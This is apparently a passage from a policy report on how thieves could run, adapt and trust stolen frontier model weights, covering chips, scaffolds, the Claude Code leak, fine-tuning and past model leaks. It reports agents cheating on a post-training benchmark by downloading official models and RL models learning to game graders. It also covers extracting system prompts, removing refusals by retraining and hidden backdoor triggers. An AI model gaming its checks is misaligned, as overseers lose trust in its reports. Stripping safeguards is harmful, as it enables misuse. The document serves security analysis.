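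| Job | Huawei chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Holding and fetching data | about 2 |
| Running a finished model | 3 to 5 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 |

These figures come mostly from a model of the hardware. Those for running an AI model are based on DeepSeek's V4 and Meituan's LongCat 2.0. If K3 behaves similarly, DeepSeek's 16,000 chips could run roughly 19,000 to 32,000 agents at the tested rate.

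The table also shows why a stolen model would suit a country with China's chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model like K3, while the same number of GB300s could in theory finish in five. A Chinese company that stole a model could skip training, where its chips are weakest, and go straight to running the model, where they are much closer to Nvidia's. The extra cost is in machines and electricity. DeepSeek's 16,000 chips would draw about 23 megawatts if they were 910Cs. The 910C uses roughly three times as much energy per token as the 950DT, which uses about as much as the GB300.

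Huawei's larger systems also fit Moonshot's advice about fast connections. The CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips so they can work as one machine, six times Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64.

Chinese chipmakers have already shown they can get a model of this size running. When Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced support for it on two generations of its systems, the Atlas A3 and the Ascend 950. Yicai's *摩尔线程完成3万亿级参数Kimi-K3.1 Pro适配 支持文本与图片推理* (2026) reports that a smaller company, Moore Threads, got the model to load and handle basic text and image requests on its MTT S5000 chips, but gives no speeds. Engineers at these companies would get no help from the developer of a stolen American model, but they could draw on their experience with K3.1 Pro.

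## System prompts, tools and agent software

A thief with a working inference engine and enough chips can send the stolen model a question and get an answer. The developer's customers also get a system prompt, tools and a scaffold that keeps the model working on long tasks. None of this is in the weights, but most of it is public or fairly easy to replace.

### What a system prompt adds

A post-trained model can already follow instructions and call tools. The system prompt supplies information the weights can't contain, such as the current date, the tools available in the conversation and news from after the training data ends. It also adjusts the model's manner to suit the product.

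Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its Claude apps. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, contains the model's name, the names of the other Claude models and a list of features that users can turn on. Willison found that the published text is only the core. During a session, Anthropic adds blocks for the features in use, including notes on memory and guidelines for web search and citation. The published prompts also leave out the tool descriptions, but Willison got those by asking Claude to copy them out. Breunig's *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) links to a public collection of extracted prompts. A thief could therefore assemble something close to the full prompt for a model already on sale, but an unreleased model may not have a finished prompt.

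Some instructions fill a gap in a particular model's knowledge. An earlier Claude prompt stated that Donald Trump was US president, because the model's answers would otherwise contradict this. Anthropic dropped the note for Opus 4.7, whose knowledge is reliable up to January 2026. A stolen model without such notes will get some recent facts wrong, but a thief could write replacement notes in an afternoon.

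A stolen model seems to lose little ability without its developer's system prompt, at least in programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before each task, while mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source agent, puts about 800. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran four models in both agents on more than 400 programming tasks, and the average success rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. The agents differ in other ways too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, but if the long prompt helped much, some of the benefit should have shown up.

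### How a scaffold works

The Oslo question took a single tool call. To fix a bug in a program, the scaffold has to repeat the same cycle many times:

1. It builds a prompt from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the bug report, and sends this to the inference engine.
2. The model writes a tool call, for example a command that searches the code for an error message.
3. The scaffold runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage, and collects the output.
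4. It adds the call and the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The loop repeats until the model replies without calling a tool, or until the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

mini-SWE-agent does little more than this. Its only tool is the command line, and its makers advertise it as a 100-line agent.

Sending the whole conversation every time makes long tasks expensive. If the instructions and the task take up p tokens and each step adds g more, then n steps send

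total input = n × p + g × n(n − 1) / 2

An agent that starts with a 10,000-token prompt and adds 1,000 tokens at each of 50 steps sends the model about 1.7 million tokens in total, because it resends the whole conversation at every step. The conversation never exceeds 60,000 tokens, and caching lets the inference engine skip most of the repeated processing.

A long conversation can outgrow the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, handle this with compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a shorter version. mini-SWE-agent has no compaction. When Liu and Han ran it with Qwen3.8-27B and a window of 131,000 tokens, the conversation overflowed on 11 of 45 hard tasks. This did only modest harm, because Claude Code and OpenCode solved only 3 of those 11. A thief short of chip memory might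 have to use a much smaller window, which would make compaction matter more. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score with a window of 20,000 tokens.

For projects that last longer than one context window, the scaffold needs memory, which can be as simple as notes in files. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes Anthropic's scaffold for long coding projects, in which the first session prepares the project and lists the features to build. Each later session makes a small change, tests it, saves the code and leaves a progress record for the next.

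A scaffold can also start sub-agents, which are separate conversations with narrower jobs. Only their results go into the main conversation, which keeps it short. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes two ways of using sub-agents. Claude Code's main agent can start them to search code or plan. METR's own Triframe scaffold uses them before every action. One gives advice, several propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one.

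The sub-agents don't all have to run on the same model. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents, usually from different companies, that took turns working on the same files, with the conversation cleared at each handover. On 75 machine-learning competitions, the pairs won medals 3.3 percentage points more often, on average, than the better agent working alone. A thief could pair a stolen model with an open-weight one in the same way.

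The simplest way to check an agent's work is to run the program's tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. Any scaffold with a command line lets an agent run tests.

### Parts the model was trained with

General-purpose scaffolds work with any model that can call tools. But developers also train models inside a particular scaffold, so a model can adapt to its tool names, its edit format and the form of a conversation after compaction. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, describes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) inside the same scaffold that customers use, with the same tool interface and chat format.

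Small models trained with particular agent software can perform much worse without it. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model learned to program while its tools were adapted to it, and removing those tools lowered its score by up to 7.7 points. Liu and Han cite a study in which models tuned on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another.

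Training on several scaffolds reduces the problem. Laguna's developers trained it partly on 1.3 billion tokens of work recorded in other companies' scaffolds. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained in only one scaffold improved by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two others. Training in all three raised those gains to 9.5 and 20.3 points.

A frontier model may hardly notice the change. Liu and Han altered Claude Code while running Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard tasks:

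| Version of Claude Code | Tasks solved out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified, three runs | 36, 35, 35 |
| No file-editing tools, two runs | 36, 37 |
| No command line | 34 |
| A release one year older | 34 |

Anthropic presumably trained Opus 5 with tools much like these, but the model did about as well without them. A thief who didn't know the original edit format could let the model edit files from a command line instead.

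Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion from a test on 16 machine-learning competitions. GPT-6.1-sol won medals in all 16 when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, but in only 6 to 11 when it ran in three scaffolds from the research literature. They attribute the advantage to training. However, the three research scaffolds are elaborate, and the test did not include a plain loop for comparison. Two of them beat DeepSeek's own scaffold when running an older DeepSeek model, but all three did worse than it with a newer one. This suggests that detailed guidance can hinder models as they improve, so a thief might do worse with an overly elaborate scaffold than with one that is too simple.

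### The same model in different scaffolds

Epoch AI, a research group that runs many tests of agents, calls the effect of scaffolds on such tests "huge" in *Why benchmarking is hard*. According to The Decoder, it found differences of up to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for this benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly. Because Epoch changed all three at once, the scaffold's contribution to the increase is unknown.

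The same month, METR found that changing the agent software had almost no effect on a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a plain loop, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. METR randomly resampled the results many times to see how much luck was involved. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

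METR noted that both commercial products are designed for a person to check in often. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering more help to a user who wasn't there. METR hadn't tested GPT-5-Codex, a related model it thought might work better in Codex.

Many comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once, so a difference due to chance can look like an effect of the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed 67% of 15 customer-service tasks in one scaffold and 40% in another. But a different model scored 73% and then 87% in two identical runs, a difference about half as large.

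Liu and Han measured this by running the same combinations again. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, without internet access because many agents in earlier runs had looked up the published fix. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model changed 26%. No scaffold was best for every model. On 391 easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. These differences could be due to chance.

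One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two agent programs on the larger set of tasks. OpenCode cuts off any reply longer than 32,000 tokens and doesn't prompt the model to continue. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed.

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three open scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Kimi K3 solved between 96.0% and 97.7% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold, while a weaker model, Inkling, solved between 84.1% and 91.6%. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in results, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. K3's scores were already so close to perfect that a better scaffold had little room to improve them.

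The largest recent gap between scaffolds comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in a plain loop and in two scaffolds with separate planning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, or 14 points higher if runs affected by a software fault are included. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but this was not true among the Claude models on these questions. The plain loop had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode, which a thief would have no reason to do.

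On coding tasks, the gap in scores between scaffolds has narrowed since 2024. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in six scaffolds. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6%, and the lowest is for the older Opus 4. The survey's table also includes a test of command-line tasks from *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026).

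| Model | Test | Best minus worst scaffold, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20 | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 4.4 | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 | Terminal-Bench Pro, 50 tasks | 0 to 8 | Vats and Golev |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, harder questions | 14 to 28 | Starace |
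| GPT-5.5 | GAIA, harder questions | 6 | Starace |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 1.7 | Dan and colleagues |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 7.5 | Dan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified, 391 tasks | 2.0 | Liu and Han |

The gap narrows partly because a model that already solves 95% of the tasks can gain at most 5 points. But Opus 5.5 solved only about 80% of Liu and Han's hardest tasks, which left more room for improvement, and Claude Code had no lead there either. A thief with a frontier model and a free scaffold would probably get nearly all of the model's ability on programming tasks that take a person a few hours. This is less certain for research that relies on the web. The tests also don't cover projects that run for weeks, where memory and compaction should matter more and developers may have private scaffolds that work much better.

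The choice of scaffold has a larger effect on token use. Vats and Golev found up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task. K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, with similar success. A thief with only one server would therefore have good reason to try several scaffolds.

### The Claude Code leak

In March 2026 outsiders obtained the source code of Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code, but not the company's model weights. Companies usually scramble a closed product's source code before they ship it. On 30 March Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map, a file that links the scrambled program to the readable original. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, found the file and published the code, more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic took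 the package down, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. The company called the leak "human error in release packaging, not a security breach", according to *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (akitaonrails, 2026).

Readers of the leaked code learned how the product worked and what Anthropic was planning, including unreleased features called Kairos and autoDream. *The Claude Code Source Leak*, by alex000kim, listed fake tools, text patterns for spotting frustrated users and an "undercover mode". Citing that analysis, Lohn told the congressional commission that the code contained a subroutine for poisoning models that try to copy the product. That defence would affect a company that trains on Claude's output, but not someone who had the weights.

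Programmers soon translated the code into Python and other languages, according to Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*. Nobody seems to have run a before-and-after test, so it is hard to say whether this made other models better. Liu and Han's results suggest that there was little to gain. Claude Code can already run other companies' models through a compatibility layer, and six of the seven models they tested came from other companies. Claude Code scored 0.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 points higher than OpenCode on the hardest tasks across all seven models, but both differences could be due to chance. The tests used later versions of Claude Code than the leaked one. Rival products may still have borrowed features that make the software more pleasant to use, which these tests don't measure.

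The leaked code would be more useful to someone who also had Claude's weights, because it shows the tools and instructions that Anthropic uses with its models. But Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, so a customer can record much of this without the leak.

Companies will probably find software and methods harder to protect than weights. RAND said the same about the architecture in its 2024 report. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to a company's techniques, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. Lohn adds that businesses are now recording their engineers' experience digitally so that agents can use it, which gives a thief more to copy.

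### The rest of the product

A commercial assistant also has features that run on separate systems. Anthropic lists several in the Opus 5 prompt, including web search, deep research, code execution and memory of past chats. A thief could replace most of them:

| Part | Replacement | Would a thief miss it? |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and deep research | A commercial search service, or a private collection of documents | Yes, for recent facts |
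| Code execution and file creation | Free sandbox software | Hardly |
| Memory and search of past chats | A database and some note files | Hardly |
| Apps, accounts and billing | Ordinary web development | Only if selling the service |
| Usage filters | None needed | No |

Search is the hardest tool to replace well, because a good index of the web is expensive to build. Renting access to one is cheap, but the queries might help an investigator find the thief. A thief who kept the model offline to avoid this would have to collect the relevant documents in advance.

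A thief would benefit from running the model without usage filters. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safety measures for abilities useful in both defence and attack, such as hacking. Some of these measures work outside the model. The Opus 5 prompt has a section for conversations in which the user chose Fable 5 and Anthropic's system redirected the query. A thief who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would therefore probably have the abilities of Mythos 5 without that redirection. Any refusals the model learned in training would remain in the weights.

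## The skill to modify and extend a stolen model

Refusals are a small part of what a model learns in post-training. It also learns to follow instructions, reason at length, call tools and keep working on a long task. A thief who steals the finished model gets all of these abilities without repeating the post-training.

### Finished models and early copies

Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, and an early copy lacks some or all of the post-training. The copy from just before post-training begins is a text predictor called the base model. Moonshot AI published the model described in *Kimi K2* (2025) in both base and post-trained form.

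A test of AI agents gives an idea of how much work a thief with a base model would still have to do. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent gets a small base model and ten hours on one H100 chip, and has to raise the model's score on a particular benchmark. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results for the same test. These are some of the scores for one base model, in percent:

| Test | Base model | Official post-trained version | Post-trained by GPT-5.6 Sol |
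|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (BFCL) | 0.0 | 84.0 | 93.5 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 21.1 | 82.2 | 75.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 6.1 | 70.1 | 56.1 |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 0.4 | 49.2 | 13.6 |
| Weighted average of seven tests | 4.5 | 44.8 | 36.5 |

The agent beat the official version on tool calls, which a program can easily check, but did badly on open-ended requests. The real gap between the two is larger than the difference in average scores, because the agent tunes a model for one benchmark at a time, while the official version is a single model that has to handle every task. In the original test, some agents cheated by downloading the official version instead of training their own.

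Post-training a frontier model is a much bigger job. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot first trained K3 on examples, then used reinforcement learning to make nine complete models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. A final model then learned from all nine. A thief who copied one of the nine might get a model that was excellent at coding but noticeably worse at other work.

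A finished model also stays as it was when stolen. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, about three months after the original. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported particularly large improvements on tasks that involve repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. To keep up, a thief would have to do this kind of training alone.

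### Memory for further training

Training takes far more memory than inference. With Adam, a standard method for updating weights, a typical set-up holds five numbers for every parameter:

| Number | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, which shows how a small change in the weight would affect the error | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weight, so that tiny updates don't vanish in rounding | 4 |
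| A running average of past gradients | 4 |
| A running average of their squares | 4 |

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 45 terabytes for K3. Just holding this in memory would take 156 B300 chips, compared with eight to run the model, and training takes more memory for intermediate results. Some update methods keep only one running average, which would cut the total to about 34 terabytes.

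The cheaper alternative is to freeze the original weights and train small add-on matrices, a method known as LoRA. Where the model would multiply an input x by a large matrix W, it now calculates

y = Wx + B(Ax)

A and B are long, thin matrices. If W is 7,168 × 7,168, it has about 51 million weights. With a thickness (or rank) of 32, A and B have about 459,000 between them, less than 1% as many. Only these need gradients and running averages. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins.

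LMSYS trained K3 in this way on 64 GB300 chips. The same chips ran an inference engine, which generated answers to maths problems, and a training program, which trained the model on those answers. Each chip had 277 GiB of memory. The engine needed up to 225 GiB of it and the training program about 155 GiB, so each released memory while the other ran. Full training would have needed about 700 GB per chip for the numbers in the table alone.

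After twelve hours of training on 64 chips, K3's score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 13 of 30 problems to 23. At $5 per chip-hour, the run would cost under $4,000. But the test cut answers off after 4,096 tokens, and K3 normally reasons for much longer, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish sooner. The run was also a joint project with Moonshot and Nvidia, so it shows what is possible on 64 chips, but not necessarily what a thief could do alone.

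The training code was the harder part. Training a layer requires running its calculation backwards to find the gradients, which inference never does. Moonshot published fast kernels for K3's recurrent layers but, according to codepointer, kept the backward version private. LMSYS could use a public library instead. A thief with an unpublished kind of layer could have PyTorch derive the backward calculation from a working forward one, but the result would probably be slow and use a lot of memory.

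Further training can also remove a model's refusals, as Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out.

### What reinforcement learning for agents needs

Developers usually teach agents new skills by reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming software, did this with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The model makes several attempts at the same coding task, and a grader gives each attempt a reward. The training program then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to

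advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of four attempts succeed and score 1 each, while the others score 0, the successes have an advantage of 0.5 and the failures −0.5. If all four succeed, training doesn't change the model, so a thief would need very hard tasks that even a frontier model sometimes fails.

Each attempt also needs its own sandbox, with the right files and software installed. Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes while training and evaluating K3, from 1,505,678 different templates. A sandbox can spend up to 98% of its time waiting for the model's next action, so Moonshot's software pauses it and frees its memory, then resumes it in as little as 49 milliseconds. Moonshot used full virtual machines because ordinary containers, which share the host's operating system, sometimes crashed when agents did something drastic.

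Other developers work on a similar scale. The Chinese company Kuaishou ran tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), and Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands in each cluster. Sandboxes mostly use ordinary processors, which are easier to get than accelerators.

Much of the software is public too. Moonshot released its sandbox system, and *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes how to connect an unmodified coding agent to sandboxes, a grader and a training program. The tasks and graders are harder to find. 许 (2026) notes in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* that Moonshot did not publish all of K3's training data, reward models and training pipeline with the weights.

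If the grader is poorly designed, the model learns to cheat. When Moonshot trained K3 to write kernels, the grader penalised tricks such as storing earlier results or lowering arithmetic precision. In web development tasks, projects that didn't build or only appeared to work earned no reward. Cursor had to add rewards during training because its model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times stopped using tools other than the command line.

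Then the training itself has to stay stable. Some of Cursor's problems would be difficult to anticipate:

- A common version of the formula above also divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose four attempts all succeed, and one earns 1.01 instead of 1.00 for slightly neater code. Dividing by the spread turns its advantage of 0.0075 into 1.73, while a success in a group with two failures gets only 1. The model would learn more from neatness than from solving the task, so Cursor left this step out.
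- With weights in one 4-bit format, a fast approximation of division made training break down after about a hundred steps. The same shortcut caused no trouble in an 8-bit format.
- In a mixture of experts, small rounding differences can make the inference engine and the training program send the same token to different experts. The training program then adjusts the wrong calculation. Cursor's engine records which experts it used, and the training program mostly follows that record.

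LMSYS built several checks for such faults before it tried to improve K3. In one, the inference engine and the training program scored the same text at every step, to confirm that changes made in training reached the running model. These details are now public, which spares a thief some expensive failures. But a model with a different design will have different faults, and engineers who have done this before are much more likely to recognise them.

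### How far outsiders have improved open models

Cursor's Composer 2 is good evidence of what an outside company can do with someone else's weights. Cursor trained all the parameters of Kimi K2.5, first on a large collection of mostly code and then with reinforcement learning. The scores are in percent:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
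| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The largest gain was on Cursor's own benchmark, which uses tasks from its engineers' work and runs in the agent software that Composer 2 trained with. Composer 2 passed Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2%, and came close to GPT-5.4, which scored 63.9%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it hardly improved on the score Moonshot reported for the original model. Cursor made the model much better at the work it cared about, with smaller gains elsewhere.

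Building on K2.5 took Cursor a lot of computing power. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports an employee's estimate that only about a quarter of the pretraining came from K2.5. If the estimate refers to computing power, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had. Cursor also used a commercial platform for reinforcement learning and inference, run by Fireworks AI, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026).

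Cursor then used the same method again on the same open weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the result, Composer 2.5, came third on an independent index of coding agents run by Artificial Analysis. The original weights evidently had plenty of room for improvement.

A state or a large company could probably do something similar with a stolen model, but it might gain less, because a frontier model has already had far more post-training than K2.5. A criminal group would more likely train add-on matrices for one narrow job, or use the model unchanged.

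AI agents are making it easier to modify a model. In March 2026, the best agent in *PostTrainBench* averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' official versions. GPT-5.6 Sol later came much closer to the developers' results with 36.5%, though it was scored on only one base model, so the two agents' scores aren't strictly comparable. A thief can also ask the stolen model to write the training code.

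### Having a model and knowing how to make one

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between stealing weights and stealing algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. In their view, weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", and the thief can run, fine-tune and profit from the model without further research and development. Insights can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but they don't provide a working one.

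Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the technique that made text predictors into useful assistants. Someone who had stolen it before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved any language model they trained. To use such a technique, a thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers. A thief without these could sell it to someone who had them.

The RAND report takes the claim about weights as a premise and does not test it. The claim holds up well if the thief has the whole model folder and public software already supports the design, as with Umans and K3, but not if the thief has only a weight file for a model with unpublished layers. Even with the whole folder, a thief may have to write and test new training code to fine-tune the model, as LMSYS did for K3 with Moonshot's help.

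The skill to extend a stolen model matters more as time passes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a rival could match the stolen model with an eighth of the computing power. A thief who had only the weights would have an ageing model and might be no better at building the next one.

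Weights reveal something about how the developer made them. Banerjee thinks they show the architecture "but not much else", while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they can expose some of the innovations used in training. Moonshot's K3 illustrates the limit of what weights reveal. If a few experts in a mixture-of-experts layer receive most of the tokens, the rest stop learning, so Moonshot adds a correction to each expert's score to spread the tokens more evenly. The final corrections are part of the model, and a thief could read all 896 of them in any such layer.

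Someone looking only at the weights file couldn't tell how Moonshot calculated the corrections, because both its method and an older one from DeepSeek leave one number per expert. DeepSeek's method raises or lowers each correction by a fixed amount after every training step, while Moonshot's calculates the value that would have balanced the latest batch. The file also doesn't include the training tasks, an explanation of how the graders worked, or a record of the experiments that failed.

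Banerjee mentions an exception in which a company trains a model on its internal documents, and a thief might then get some of the company's secrets just by asking the model. The answers could be wrong or incomplete, so the thief would need to run experiments to check them. A skilled team could also use the working model to guess at some of the training methods, but it would have to test those guesses by training its own models.

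### Whether to trust the copy

A thief has no training records, so they can't look up whether the developer taught the model any hidden behaviour. A hidden trigger is a phrase or situation that makes a model act differently, for example by writing code with a security flaw. An identifying mark can work the same way, but its trigger merely makes the model give a reply its owner would recognise.

Banerjee suggests in a short blog post that a developer could train in a secret passphrase and later type it into a suspicious service to see whether the model behind it was stolen. The post doesn't report that any company does this. The check works only if the developer can send prompts to the copy, so a state that kept the model on private machines would have little to fear from it. A trigger that damaged the model's work could still do harm there.

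Ordinary testing is unlikely to find either one. If 10,000 varied prompts produce nothing strange, the thief can be fairly confident that strange behaviour occurs on fewer than 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind, but a trigger could be far rarer. K3's vocabulary allows about 10⁵² different ten-token phrases, so trying to guess a trigger of that length is hopeless. Comparing the copy with the developer's paid service wouldn't help either, because both would probably have the same trigger.

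Unlike a customer, a thief with the weights can examine the model's internal calculations. The thief might find that certain inputs set off unusual activity, but would have to know what normal activity looks like and try inputs close enough to a hidden behaviour's trigger. Further training might weaken the behaviour, but without knowing the trigger, the thief couldn't check whether the behaviour was gone.

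If the thief publishes the weights, the owner could identify them without a secret mark by comparing a few tensors with the original. Retraining every parameter would change their values but normally leave the tensor shapes the same.

In practice, the thief could limit what the copy can do by running it without internet access, keeping it away from sensitive systems and having people or another model review its code. These precautions take time and more chips, and a weaker reviewer may miss a subtle flaw. A criminal group might accept the risk, but a government that wanted the model to write military software would have to take it much more seriously.

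## How quickly outsiders got leaked and raw models running

Outsiders got Kimi K3 running on its first day partly because Moonshot AI wanted them to. Four older cases are closer to theft. In October 2022, hackers stole the models of NovelAI, which sells an image generator. In March 2023, somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA language models a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu, which turned out to be Mistral's. Two months later, xAI released Grok-1 on purpose, but as a raw base model with minimal code.

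The times below run from the moment the files became public:

| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What got out | Image models and source code | Weights in four sizes, with the tokenizer; Meta's code was already public | Quantized GGUF files, with settings and tokenizer inside | Weights, code and tokenizer |
| What was missing | Some features of the paid product | Post-training | Full-precision weights | Post-training, and xAI's own training software |
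| Who made it run | Stable Diffusion hobbyists | Individual downloaders, then Georgi Gerganov | Users of llama.cpp | xAI's own code, then arki05 and Gerganov |
| First working copy | A few days at most | About 1 day | Within a day | Possible at once on a large server |
| Version for ordinary hardware | The same few days | About 8 days | Within a day | 5 days, but still far too big for a laptop |
| Quality against the original | Close, with some mismatched pictures | Same weights, but no public service to compare with | Some loss likely from quantization; nobody outside could measure it | Unknown, because xAI's chatbot used a further-trained version |

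### Designs that people already knew

NovelAI had built its models on Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights and code. Hobbyists were already running Stable Diffusion on home graphics cards with a free program by the developer AUTOMATIC1111. According to Genius-Society's *NovelAI Mirror*, many packages for using the stolen models at home were just the models bundled with that program.

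NovelAI had changed the design, though. Stable Diffusion passes the user's text through a separate model, CLIP, and uses the output of CLIP's last layer. NovelAI explained in a blog post that its models used the second-to-last layer. Both layers give output of the same size, so the stolen weights would load and produce images with either one. The hackers had also taken the source code, so outsiders could look up the right layer. Early users had to patch AUTOMATIC1111's program by hand, apparently to switch layers. *NovelAI Tutorial*, a community guide, says the patch was no longer needed with the version of 9 October, released a few days after the leak.

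Outsiders had less to work out with LLaMA, because Meta had published code for running it, and almost nothing to work out with Miqu. Dataconomy (2024) reproduces a post in which Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer and said Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2. Inference engines had supported Llama 2 for half a year by the time Miqu leaked.

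Grok-1 was the least familiar design of the four. *xAI releases Grok base model* describes a mixture of experts with 314 billion parameters, trained with xAI's own software, which was built on the programming language Rust and Google's JAX library. Most outside tools used PyTorch. In *Request to support xai-org/grok-1*, ai-jz pointed out that xAI's code mixed the architecture with implementation details such as 8-bit storage and how the model was split among chips. ai-jz had read about the mistakes outsiders made with Gemma, and asked for somebody who knew JAX to port the code and check the result. A thief who stole a company's serving code would probably find architecture and implementation details mixed in the same way, on a larger scale.

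Porting Grok-1 to llama.cpp took five days. arki05 wrote most of the port (*Add grok-1 support*, 2024), and Gerganov, who started llama.cpp, approved it on 22 March. arki05 fixed a bug in ε, the setting that outsiders had got wrong with Llama 2, and Gerganov corrected the type of positional rotation. Both could check their work against xAI's code.

All four cases started from a known design, the developer's own code, or both, so they don't show how long it would take outsiders to get a model with secret layers running. The unfinished work on Gemma 3n is still the best guide to that.

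### Files that settled the details

Miqu ran so quickly because it came as GGUF files, which llama.cpp could open without any guessing. *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* lists test results dated 29 January, the day after the upload. They include some runs of the 2-bit version with different values of the positional base:

| Positional base | Perplexity on 512-token passages |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 4.66 |
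| 100,000 | 4.78 |
| 50,000 | 4.88 |
| 10,000 (Llama 2's value) | 5.34 |

A thief with only Miqu's tensors would have recognised the shapes of Llama 2 70B and probably tried Llama 2's RoPE base first. Perplexity would have been 15% higher than with a base of 500,000, but still low enough for sensible text. The thief might well have stopped there and only later found that the model did badly on long documents.

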